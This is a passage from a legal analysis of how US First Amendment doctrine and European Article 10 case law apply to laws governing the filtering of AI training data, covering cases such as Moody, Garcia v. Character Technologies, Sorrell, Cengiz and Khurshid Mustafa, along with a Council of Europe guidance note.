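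If choosing training data is not expressive, the editorial cases do not apply and the developer is like the shopping mall. The state would probably compare a corpus to the law schools' recruiting interviews. But Kagan noted in *Moody* that the law schools could not have lost on the ground that the regulated activity was not expressive if the statute had affected what happened in class. A law regulating the viewpoints in a corpus would be aimed at what models output, so it would be more like a rule about classes.

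### A selection that nobody sees

The comparison with a newspaper has an obvious weakness. Readers can see what an editor has chosen and compare it with other papers, whereas outsiders rarely see a training corpus. Kagan described the protected activity as selecting other people's speech, organising it and presenting it, but a developer does not present its corpus to anyone. The finished model is not a compilation either, since it generates new text.

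Defenders can reply that *Moody* does not require the audience to connect a particular item with the compiler, but this helps only a little, because in all the earlier cases the audience saw the result. A more convincing argument is that the model's answers are the expressive product and choosing the corpus is part of making them. A law prescribing which books a reporter consults would interfere with the reporter's article, even though readers never see the list. The developer's claim would then depend on whether the model's output is the developer's speech, which the courts have not settled.

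The developer's claim also depends on how much the corpus affects the output. The Court said in *Hurley* that every group in a parade affects its message. But a 1,000-token document is one ten-billionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus, and forcing a developer to include it would have no detectable effect. The developer has a stronger case against a rule that covers a whole subject or point of view, just as a user has a stronger complaint about a missing subject than about one missing paper.

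Even then, the developer could use later training to discourage the model from repeating the unwanted material. Under the Florida statute, the Miami Herald could argue with a candidate's reply but still had to print it. An order to include text in a corpus is therefore a less direct intrusion than the statute, unless the state also forbids that later training.

### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full but wrote separately about algorithms. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that choice even though the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful. She was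 also unsure about feeds that just give each user more of what that user already likes. The privacy group EPIC argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that her views matter because the majority needed her vote.

Barrett's examples fit pretraining filters closely, since a classifier judges documents that no person at the company will read. In the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, a language model picked the blocklist terms, but people chose the subject and decided how cautious to be, which puts that filter closer to her example of protected speech. A developer that told a model to discard whatever it considered harmful would have a weaker claim to protection. Barrett added that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer might therefore have no editorial claim, and its American users would have to rely on *Lamont*.

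Barrett only asked these questions, but several courts have built on them. The judge in the Character.AI suicide case cited her when declining to treat a chatbot's output as speech. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) considered a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. It placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them, and said courts must examine each platform separately. By contrast, the Third Circuit had treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Brown discusses. TikTok lost that case because the federal statute that shields platforms from liability covers only content that others provide. A developer that claims its model's output as its own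 speech could be denied the statute's protection for the same reason.

Meta, Google and TikTok then each challenged the California law separately. In its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (August 5, 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to stop the state from enforcing it. Judge Edward Davila distinguished two stages in how each company builds a feed. The company first removes material that breaks its published standards, then ranks the rest by predicting what a particular user will watch or like. He regarded the removal stage as expressive because it applied rules that people had written, which carried a "moral valence" and kept some content out of everyone's feed.

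The companies said that their ranking also conveyed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the algorithm based its predictions on the user's own history, which made the feed "merely a mirror". Companies don't show a teenager a video because they approve of its subject. In Davila's view, it didn't matter that engineers had set the algorithm's goals and monitored it.

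A filter for hazardous material would be protected under Davila's distinction. It works before anything reaches the public, uses no data about users and applies a judgment that certain content is too harmful to include. Davila treated YouTube's ban on promoting voter suppression as a moral judgment even though YouTube justified it by the risk of serious harm. Developers justify removing weapons material the same way. Still, this part of the order is dicta, because the California law exempts content moderation. Davila was also discussing posts that users see, and he noted that further evidence could change the outcome.

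He rejected a separate argument based on minors' right to receive information, because the law removes nothing and minors can still search for what they want. A filtering mandate would differ because users cannot search a model for documents it was not trained on. The state would answer that they can search the web. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, reports that the digital-rights group EFF has argued that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, similarly objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently.

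Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), accuses the court of seizing on a question that nobody had fully briefed and that Barrett never answered. EPIC (2026), which supported California in the case, welcomed the ruling and argues that features designed to maximise engagement operate regardless of content. The companies appealed. Davila refused to block the law in the meantime (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026), and in September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block it (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

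Barthold, writing before the San Jose ruling, calls the search for a human choice legally wrong and unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in the stacks, yet the First Amendment covers both paintings and libraries. Barthold thinks it is enough that a person made some choice along the way and that the end product is expressive. He reads *Hurley* as protecting the parade whether or not its organisers excluded anyone. This reading is broader than Kagan's, which stresses that the organisers had decided to exclude a message they disliked. A developer defending a safety filter doesn't need the broader reading, because it has excluded something on purpose.

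### Filters that express nothing

Most pretraining filters have no expressive purpose. Companies remove near-copies because training on them wastes computing power, and garbled pages because they make the model worse. If every filter counted as speech, a company could invoke the First Amendment against almost any regulation of how it prepares data. Kagan wrote in *Moody* that an organisation may be expressing itself in one function and not in another, so a court could examine a developer's filters one at a time, as Davila did with the stages of a feed.

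Classifiers that score quality are harder cases. Brown describes an argument by West and colleagues that moderation expresses values whereas recommendation only predicts behaviour. The argument could also apply to quality scores, since they are predictions too. Brown answers that whether a prediction is expressive depends on what someone is trying to predict and why. He argues that a newspaper editor who prints only what readers find engaging has still made an expressive choice, and so has a platform that promotes posts likely to appeal to people who usually disagree. A developer could make the same argument about a classifier that it uses to select textbooks over gossip.

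A developer could hardly claim that an accidental exclusion expresses its opinion. For example, standard quality rules would have removed most of Reflection AI's web text on mathematics, and a law requiring developers to correct that error would not override anyone's opinion of mathematics. The Florida court in the e-ventures case might still protect the developer, since it refused to examine Google's motives, but under Davila's approach the state would have a good chance of winning.

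## The view that rules on training data do not regulate speech

Readers and developers can claim a speech right only if someone is speaking when a model answers, or at least when a company assembles a training corpus. Several writers deny that anyone speaks through a model's answers, and their arguments extend fairly easily to the corpus. If they are right, a law requiring developers to filter out weapons research is more like a safety standard for a machine than censorship, and courts should be much more willing to uphold it.

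### Answers that nobody speaks

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that AI outputs are not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights. Developers build a system that can output nearly anything, so most of its answers concern things they have never thought about. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak their children's words. Users ask for something they did not already have in mind, so the outputs are not their speech either. The model has no constitutional rights, since the First Amendment covers only people in the United States and American citizens abroad. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it cannot claim as its own speech something that none of them said.

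Salib still thinks the Constitution limits what the state can do. In his account, the First Amendment has a core, which is speech itself, and a periphery of things that help people speak, such as listening, theatres and loudspeakers. Laws about the periphery face milder tests because they usually do less damage. A ban on punk rock stops a band from playing it anywhere, whereas a noise limit still lets the band play in the daytime or more quietly. Salib puts AI outputs in the periphery, both as something people have an interest in hearing and as a tool for producing their own speech.

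*Lamont* fits this ranking poorly, because the reader won even though the propaganda came from abroad. Salib can cite *Mandel*, where the listeners lost, but that decision rested on Congress's power over immigration, and no comparable power is involved in a dispute about training data.

Salib writes about model outputs and doubts that rules on training data would be enough. He argues that nobody can read the rules a model learns, so no selection of documents can guarantee that it is safe, and regulators need to test its outputs. A state defending a filtering mandate could still use his constitutional argument. If a model is only a tool for speech, its corpus is material used to make that tool, and it would be odd to give the corpus stronger protection than the model.

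### Speech without intention

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model's output is not protected speech because no one intends what it says. A black armband worn to protest the Vietnam War is protected, unlike scraps of black cloth on a factory floor, because the wearer meant something by it. They argue that intention requires sentience and self-awareness, which models lack, and that the First Amendment protects only human speech in any case. Developers have intentions, but not about any particular sentence a model produces, and they tend to disown the results. Google's help pages, for example, state that Gemini's suggestions in its office software do not represent Google's views. Such a disclaimer would weaken a developer's claim to an editor's rights in its model's output.

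If there is no speech, the argument continues, users have nothing to receive. A city that removes a rock from a park does not violate the right to receive information of someone who found the rock profound. What users write with a model's help is protected, but they have no constitutional right to the best writing tool, just as a sculptor has no right to a machine gun for shaping marble. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026 reports that at least one court has refused to recognise a right to listen to captive macaques. The essay would protect AI content to the extent that a human contributed to what it expresses, which is roughly how the US Copyright Office decides who counts as an author.

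Some of the factual premises in *Intentionally Unintentional* are now outdated, including the statement that generative AI cannot make significant innovations, but its argument from intention does not depend on them. A more serious problem in applying this argument to filtering is that developers, as Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge, make "opinionated decisions" about which data to include. A company may not intend any particular answer and still intend to leave out instructions for making nerve agents. They respond that an "insignificant filter" does not turn a model's output into speech, but they do not say how much filtering would be significant.

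Atkinson and colleagues would still give users some constitutional protection. People use a model's answers in their own speech, so a law that curtails those answers can affect what people say later. The lowest constitutional test, which requires only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, would in their view let the government invent an excuse for almost anything. They therefore favour a weak version of intermediate scrutiny, the test that American courts use for content-neutral rules. Under that version, a state would still have to give a real reason for a filtering mandate.

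### What the judge decided in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court came close to deciding whether a model's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, Google and others after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive.

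On May 21, 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Earlier cases had let a beer vendor and a lecturer who handed out contraceptives defend the rights of the people they supplied. But users could have a right to the chatbot's output only if it was speech, and the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the chatbot with video-game characters and social media, but in her view they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive in the same way.

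The judge left open whether a model's output is speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before either side had presented evidence, and found only that the defendants had not yet made their case. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is scornful of her reasoning but points out that she limited her finding to this stage of the case, which defence lawyers could read as an invitation to try again later. She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. A claim that a model was defective because its developer had trained it on weapons manuals would be hard to place in either category.

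In July 2025 the judge refused the defendants an immediate appeal, noting that the case would continue even if they won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or to reopen the case for good cause.

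No appeals court ruled on the question, and other judges are free to disagree with the order, but it may still influence later rulings. The free-speech group FIRE had urged the judge to allow the appeal because, according to its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), early rulings on new media sometimes become defaults for decades. The judge did not address in the order whether a corpus is speech.

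### Code that people read and code that machines run

Courts have more experience with computer code, which people can read but which also instructs machines. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version a programmer writes, was expressive because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein*, though often quoted, is not binding precedent.

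The later rulings protect code but don't make it very hard to regulate. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected, but said intermediate scrutiny applies to a rule aimed at what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a magazine's website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech, but held that the order targeted the program's function.

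Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases separately to a language model's training algorithms and its weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write them in human-readable languages and discuss them with one another. They think it probably does not protect the weights, the trillions of numbers that training produces. Nobody uses weights to communicate with other people, so they are more like object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which the holding in *Bernstein* did not cover.

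A corpus does not fit neatly with either the algorithms or the weights. It is the most readable part of the system, since it consists of articles, books and web pages that people wrote for other people. But readability is only half of the test, because algorithms are also protected as a way for engineers to share ideas, and a developer does not usually assemble a corpus to communicate anything. Even if a court treated the corpus like the weights, a mandate's defenders would still have to address the model's outputs. Mark and Scher, unlike Salib, think the First Amendment probably protects outputs when a person uses a model as a tool for expression.

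The newest appellate ruling on code is more helpful to the state. New Jersey makes it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the argument that all code is protected, compared building purely functional code to building a car engine, and affirmed the dismissal of the case. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the unanimous ruling set out a new five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment covers code.

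Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, a gun-control group's account of the ruling, explains that challengers must show that the particular use of code the law burdens is expressive, not just that code could be used expressively. A court applying this test to a filtering mandate would consider what the developer does with the documents, which is to train a model, rather than what the documents say. In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, alleging that appeals courts are split over when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed's petition, 2026).

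### Prescription records and printing ink

Even if a court held that a model's output is not speech, the corpus would still consist of things people had written, and the Supreme Court has been willing to protect much drier material. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs. Pharmacies sold these records to data companies, whose reports helped drug manufacturers' sales staff tailor their pitches to individual doctors. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented.

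Vermont argued that it was regulating conduct, because the records were a commodity. The Court struck down the law by six votes to three. It said that creating and disseminating information is speech, and compared the law to one banning trade magazines from buying ink. It did not decide whether the records were speech, because the law failed either way: it singled out marketers while letting many others use the same information.

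A filtering mandate would closely resemble the Vermont law in *Sorrell*. Anyone could read, quote or teach from a paper on making viruses more transmissible, but AI developers could not train on it. On the broadest reading of *Sorrell*, the First Amendment protects almost any data that someone eventually uses to produce protected speech, so the mandate would probably be unconstitutional.

The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute rejects that reading because it could leave almost no room to regulate online content. It notes that *Sorrell* concerned information that people had recorded for other people to use, and proposes that protection should weaken as the link to a human expressive choice weakens. This approach would not help most developers challenging a mandate. A company that objects to removing virology papers has usually collected them along with the rest of the web, without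 choosing them. A developer that had deliberately collected them to build a research model would have a much better claim.

The comparison with ink also depends on whether the buyer uses it to produce speech. Restricting a magazine's ink is a problem because the magazine is speech. If a model's output is not speech, a restriction on its training data lacks that connection to speech, so challengers who rely on *Sorrell* must still show that outputs are speech. They would not need to show this if the law also stopped developers from publishing a corpus for others to read, because that would directly restrict the dissemination of information.

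### Rules that depend on what a page says

American courts often uphold laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. In an example from *Sorrell*, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government needed the cards to run the draft. The law would also have applied to someone who burned his card to light a cigarette.

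A rule against hazardous virology in training data depends on what the data says. Two chemistry papers could have the same length and format and come from the same journal, but one describes how to make a toxin and the other how to make bubble bath. Training on either involves the same physical process and the same amount of computing, yet a similar rule for chemistry would forbid only the toxin paper, which can be identified only by its content. Salib uses toxins and bubble bath to make the same point about outputs. He concedes that if outputs were protected speech, many safety laws would count as content-based and face strict scrutiny.

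A limit on the computing power used in training or a ban on using stolen files would avoid this difficulty, because either rule would apply regardless of the documents' content. But neither could replace a biosecurity filter, which has to pick out documents by subject.

A legislature also cannot solve the problem by labelling speech as conduct. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that two lower courts upheld the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 31, 2026), the Supreme Court disagreed in the case of a counsellor who only talked to her clients. Justice Gorsuch wrote, "The First Amendment is no word game" (quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*). Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides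 with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reports that the vote was 8–1 and that the case went back to the lower courts for a stricter test.

*Chiles* would make it risky to defend a filtering mandate only by calling it a rule on "data preparation". But the case concerned a person speaking to her clients, and the Court found that Colorado had allowed some viewpoints and forbidden others. A rule excluding all papers on enhancing viruses from training data applies regardless of the viewpoint they express. *Chiles* also does not settle whether training a model is speech.

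### Training as manufacturing

The best answer to the bubble-bath problem is that training is a manufacturing process. Software cuts each document into tokens, turns them into numbers and adjusts the model's weights to improve its prediction of the next token. Nobody reads the document or receives a message from it. The mandate forbids one industrial use of the text, and anyone may still read the original, reprint it or paste it into a chatbot. On this account, the mandate refers to content because content determines what the finished model can do, just as a rule on chemical ingredients refers to their composition.

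Case law gives this argument some support. The laws in *Junger* and *Corley* restricted programs because of what the programs could do, and courts applied the milder test even though people could read the code. Salib also cites *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open. The rule depended on what the films showed, but the Court treated it as content-neutral because the city was worried about effects on the neighbourhood, such as crime. *Renton* is weak support, though, because the Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a rule that is content-based on its face faces strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent.

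The comparison with *Renton* also fails because the harms arise differently. Crime around a cinema does not depend on the audience learning anything from the film. A biosecurity filter mostly guards against someone reading a model's answer and using it to make a weapon, so the state is worried about what information will reach a reader. It is therefore hard to argue that the law regulates only manufacturing.

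The argument is stronger for models that act on their own. An AI agent that finds a flaw in a power company's network can break in without explaining anything to anyone, so a filter that removed its ability to break in would not deprive any reader of an answer. But the same security papers can teach a model both to explain an attack and to carry one out, so a mandate to filter out those papers would often remove both abilities.

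Treating training purely as manufacturing would also give the state more power than most defenders of safety filters want. The same argument would support a law requiring developers to train on "all lawful viewpoints", or a law ordering them to leave out criticism of the governor. Salib would reply that the public's interest in listening still limits what the state may do, and Atkinson and colleagues would keep their weak form of intermediate scrutiny. A judge who accepted the manufacturing argument would need some such limit, and the state would then have to show why it needed the filter.

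## Europe's Article 10 and the duty to protect a plural supply of information

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights names the freedom to receive information. A European who objects to a filtered model can therefore rely on that freedom directly, whereas an American court may first have to decide whether anyone is speaking. The Convention also sometimes requires a state to act, even in disputes between private parties, while the First Amendment mostly limits what the government can do. Both differences help people who object to filtering, but the case law is much more useful against a state that orders filtering than against a company that chooses it.

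### Information that the state holds

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 states bound by the Convention, at first read the freedom to receive information narrowly. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), a carpenter lost a job at a naval museum after a security check and asked to see the secret police file behind the decision. The court held that Article 10 basically stops a government from cutting people off from information that others are willing to give them, and that it gave Leander no right to the file. This is close to the American willing-speaker rule, and it is just as unhelpful to a user who complains that a company left something out.

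In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), forty women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory in Manfredonia argued that the authorities should have told them about the risks and what to do in an emergency. An accident at the factory in 1976 had released arsenic compounds and put 150 people in hospital. The court held that Article 10 did not oblige Italy to collect and publish such information on its own initiative, at least in those circumstances. The women still won under Article 8, which protects private and family life, because they needed the information to judge the danger to their homes. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2023) cites *Roche v. United Kingdom* (2005), in which a former soldier sought records of gas tests, as another early case where the court refused to read a duty to disseminate information into Article 10.

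In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the court moved toward a right of access to state-held information, holding that one can arise when someone needs the information to exercise their own freedom of expression. A Hungarian human rights group studying how police chose public defenders had asked police departments for the lawyers' names and the number of times each had been appointed. Two departments refused. The authorities had classed the information as personal data, according to Liberties' *The Right to Information Is a Human Right, Strasbourg Rules*. The court found a violation, but Media Defence's *The European Court of Human Rights and Access to Information* notes that the ruling stopped short of a full right of access.

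To decide whether a refusal engages Article 10, the court looks at four things:

1. why the person wants the information;
2. whether the information is of public interest;
3. whether the person has a role in informing the public, as a journalist, researcher or campaign group does;
4. whether the information is ready and available.

Suppose a national research agency builds a model and filters its training data. A journalist who asks for the agency's existing list of blocked websites could meet all four criteria. A user who asks the agency to train a new model on the documents it removed would almost certainly fail the fourth, because no such model exists. The ruling does not cover a private developer's training data, because the state does not hold it.

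### Satellite dishes and blocked websites

Claimants have done better when the state has cut them off from an existing source. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to demonstrate a satellite dish at a trade fair by showing a Soviet television programme, but the Swiss authorities would not allow this without Soviet consent. The company won, even though it wanted to sell dishes and had no particular interest in the programme. The court reasoned that Article 10 protects the means of receiving information as well as the information itself, because restricting the means also restricts reception.

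A user could argue that a language model is also a means of reception. People increasingly use these models to find out what is on the web, and an order to remove material from the training data makes them less useful for that. The comparison is imperfect because a model produces new text, whereas a satellite dish relays a programme unchanged. But *Autronic* makes it harder for a state to argue that it has regulated only technology.

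In two later cases, blocks aimed at one website also took down unrelated ones. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block a website that it considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The authorities blocked all of Google Sites, a hosting service, including a doctoral student's academic pages. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), officials blocked an internet address to suppress a collection of cannabis-themed stories. This also took down an electronic publishing news site that shared the address. The Strasbourg court found violations in both cases because the law had let officials block unrelated sites without adequate safeguards.

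These are the most useful precedents for challenging an over-broad filter that a state has ordered. An order that made developers set a very low filtering threshold would similarly remove harmless chemistry pages from the training data. But those pages would stay online, whereas Yıldırım's readers could not reach his site at all.

*Kalda v. Estonia* (2016) is a closer precedent for a state-run model. Estonia let prisoners use some official legal websites but refused one prisoner access to three other sites with legal information, also run by public bodies. The court held that Article 10 does not oblige states to give prisoners internet access, but that once Estonia had granted some access, refusing particular sites was an interference it had to justify, and it had failed to do so. By analogy, a state would not have to justify never building a public chatbot, but if it built one and then removed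 a subject, it might have to justify the removal. A state would reply that Estonia had blocked existing pages, whereas an agency assembling a corpus is deciding what to create.

### When a private party is in the way

The First Amendment would not stop a private landlord from banning satellite dishes. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), an Iraqi family near Stockholm used a dish to watch programmes in Arabic and Farsi. Their private landlord demanded its removal under the lease, a Swedish court agreed, and the family had to move out. The European Court of Human Rights held Sweden responsible because the Swedish court had enforced the lease without giving enough weight to the family's right to receive information. The family had no other way to watch those programmes at the time, and the European court considered them important for keeping in touch with their culture and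 language.

A model's user could try the same route by suing a developer at home, losing, and then complaining that the national court had ignored Article 10. But Mustafa's landlord had interfered with equipment the family owned and with broadcasters who wanted to reach them, whereas a developer that leaves documents out of its own product interferes with neither. The user would also need a claim in national law, such as breach of contract, and few users have a contract that promises them a model trained on virology.

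*Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003) is more discouraging. Residents of a town in north-east England wanted to collect signatures in a privately owned shopping centre against a plan to build on a playing field, and the owner refused. The court found no violation, because the residents could still campaign in the streets, door to door or through the local press. It added that a state might have to step in if a private owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of free expression, as could happen in a town run entirely by one company.

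On that reasoning, a user who can open the missing paper in a browser has a weak complaint. The complaint would be stronger if people came to depend on a few models for nearly everything they read and those models all had the same gap. Even then, a court would have to decide what the state should have done. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its Article 10 decisions, a positive duty depends on a fair balance between the individual and the community and must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The court has mostly found such duties in employment disputes and cases about the safety of journalists, and those duties are not much like an order to retrain a model.

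### Pluralism

States have a more demanding duty in broadcasting. *Manole v. Moldova* (2009) concerned political control of the public broadcaster. The court called the state the ultimate guarantor of pluralism, meaning a real range of sources and opinions. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a company won a television licence in 1999 but received no broadcasting frequencies for almost ten years. The court held that Italy needed a legal framework that guaranteed effective pluralism.

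The court has also let states require balance from private media. Moldova revoked the licence of the private channel NIT after repeated sanctions for one-sided political news, and in 2022 the Strasbourg court found no violation. The US Supreme Court's decisions on newspapers and social media feeds weigh strongly against such requirements. A European law that required the most widely used chatbots to reflect a range of political views would therefore be far more likely to survive a legal challenge than the "all lawful viewpoints" law discussed earlier. However, the Strasbourg court treated television as a special case because of its reach and influence.

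Developers could reply that they have Article 10 rights too. The guide confirms that profit-making companies do, citing *Google v. Russia* (2025). Russia had fined Google for refusing to take down YouTube content and to restore a pro-government television channel's account. The court found a violation, and treated being forced to carry a message as a restriction too. A developer could use the judgment against an order to remove documents or an order to include them.

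Pluralism is a good argument against filtering out political viewpoints or neglected languages. It is a poor argument against filtering out weapons instructions, because removing a nerve agent recipe from a corpus doesn't remove any opinions about chemical weapons.

### Which users can complain

The European Court of Human Rights hears only applicants who are victims of the violation they allege, and two Turkish cases show how much victim status depends on what the applicant lost. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor, brought one case and joined the other.

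In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), the law academic Yaman Akdeniz complained that Turkey had blocked two music sites he used, Myspace and Last.fm, over a copyright dispute. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint without a full hearing on the merits because it did not consider him a victim. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), he and two other law academics complained that Turkey had blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages. The court accepted that they were victims, although the order was not aimed at them, and found a violation because Turkish law gave no basis for blocking the whole site.

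| What mattered | *Akdeniz* | *Cengiz* | User of a model filtered by state order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Many other ways to hear music | No equivalent to YouTube | The original documents, and any model outside the order |
| Content | Music, with little bearing on public debate | Political and academic material | Depends on the subject removed |
| Use | Ordinary listener | Active users who relied on it for their work | Strongest for a researcher or journalist |
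| Extent of the loss | Two whole sites | A whole site | One subject, with the rest of the model working |

Most users of a filtered model would be closer to the applicant in *Akdeniz*. A curious person who gets a vague answer about toxins has lost one source among several. A pharmacologist who uses a model every day to search the literature on nerve agents and their antidotes has a better case, particularly if the order covers every developer and she cannot switch to an unfiltered model. She would still have to prove that a filter caused the gap in the model's answers, whereas the blocking of YouTube in Turkey was obvious to everyone there.

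Neither case helps against voluntary filtering, since in both of them a state had ordered the block.

### Coverage without a speaker

Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, argues that freedom of expression in European law should cover AI output because of the people who read it. He thinks neither the software nor its programmers qualify as the speaker. Article 10 gives rights to "everyone", which the court has extended to companies but which hardly includes software, and he rejects the programmers for much the same reason as Salib. Katja de Vries, whom he cites, adds that a machine could not be the victim of a violation and so could not bring a case.

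None of this matters if the right belongs to the reader. Bassini points to *Cengiz*, where users had a claim even though the state had not targeted them. He cites *Khurshid Mustafa* for the point that the right can extend to culture and entertainment as well as politics. He concludes that the Strasbourg court could review any measure that limits what generative AI can "say" the same way it reviews restrictions on other online speech.

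The argument has the same gap as the American version, because it concerns AI output and not the training corpus. Bassini also distinguishes coverage from protection, since a court may agree that Article 10 applies to a rule and still uphold it. He is cautious about positive duties too. The European Court of Human Rights referred to the public's right to be "properly informed" in a 1979 case, but it dropped "properly" in later cases and has never recognised a general right not to be misinformed.

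National constitutions may give users a different basis for a claim. Germany's Basic Law protects everyone's right to inform themselves from "generally accessible sources", which include a scientific paper on the open web but not a developer's private corpus. A German user would therefore have to argue that the filter hinders access to the paper itself, which it does not. Bassini finds that national courts have not ruled consistently on whether users can invoke free expression directly against online platforms.

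### What the Council of Europe says about training data

The most direct official statement on training data and Article 10 is the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council's steering committee on media and the information society adopted in December 2025. The Council of Europe drew up the Convention and is separate from the EU. The note is committee guidance, so it does not bind states, companies or the Strasbourg court, which had not yet ruled on generative AI when the committee wrote it.

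The committee warns that poor or unrepresentative training data can make a model's output biased or misleading, and that this can seriously harm free expression, including people's right to receive information. This connects the training data to the output, a step that Bassini and most American writers leave out. But the committee is concerned with distortion, and its examples are stereotypes about gender and race, and misinformation in the source material. A model that covers medicine but omits how to enhance a virus is incomplete, and a claimant would have to read the passage very broadly to call that bias.

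The committee's second concern is language. English is overrepresented in training data, so people who speak smaller languages are less likely to get good information in their own language. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) had professional editors mark the mistakes in Latvian texts written by three models. TildeOpen, which the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages, made fewer than one mistake per 100 words, while Google's Gemma 2 made almost ten. The test was small and measured the quality of the language rather than the accuracy of the content. Still, someone who reads only Latvian may lose more through this unintended imbalance than through any safety filter.

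The committee warns that filters designed without proportion risk becoming undue influence, manipulation or, at worst, censorship. This warning is about a later stage than pretraining, when developers tune a model and add guardrails, though critics of pretraining filters are likely to quote it. The committee's example is a model that declines to explain how to develop weapons. The committee also says that inadequate moderation can spread hate speech, and that states should address harmful and illegal content. The note could equally support a government defending a narrow filter or a user challenging a broad one.

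The committee recommends that states consider investing in diverse and representative datasets, open to independent audit, and that they work with developers to correct gaps in pretraining data. These recommendations apply the state's positive duty under Article 10. They call for governments to add to the supply of text, but do not address forcing a developer to restore documents that it removed for safety.

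### The three-part test

A state that interferes with the freedom to receive information must show that the interference meets three conditions under Article 10(2). First, it must be "prescribed by law", which means that the law must be public, be clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and have safeguards against abuse. Second, it must pursue one of the listed aims. Third, it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that the state needs a pressing reason and must not go further than that reason justifies. The court says it reads the exceptions strictly and that states must establish the need convincingly, but it also leaves national authorities some room for judgment, known as the margin of appreciation.

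The Turkish cases show that the first part of the test, which requires a legal basis, is more than a formality, and it could decide cases where officials pressure developers to filter. If a minister phones a developer and hints at trouble unless certain research is left out of the next training corpus, and no statute allows this, the interference fails the test, and a court need not ask whether the research was dangerous. The claimant's difficulty would be proving that the call caused the filtering.

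A government that wants to prevent biological attacks would rarely have trouble with the second part of the test, a legitimate aim, which leaves the third, necessity. European judges do not presume that content-based laws are invalid, so they would go straight to how much the filter removes and whether a less restrictive measure would work. How a carefully drafted safety statute would fare depends on evidence about filters, which is discussed later in this report.

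### Is the EU's Code of Practice an interference?

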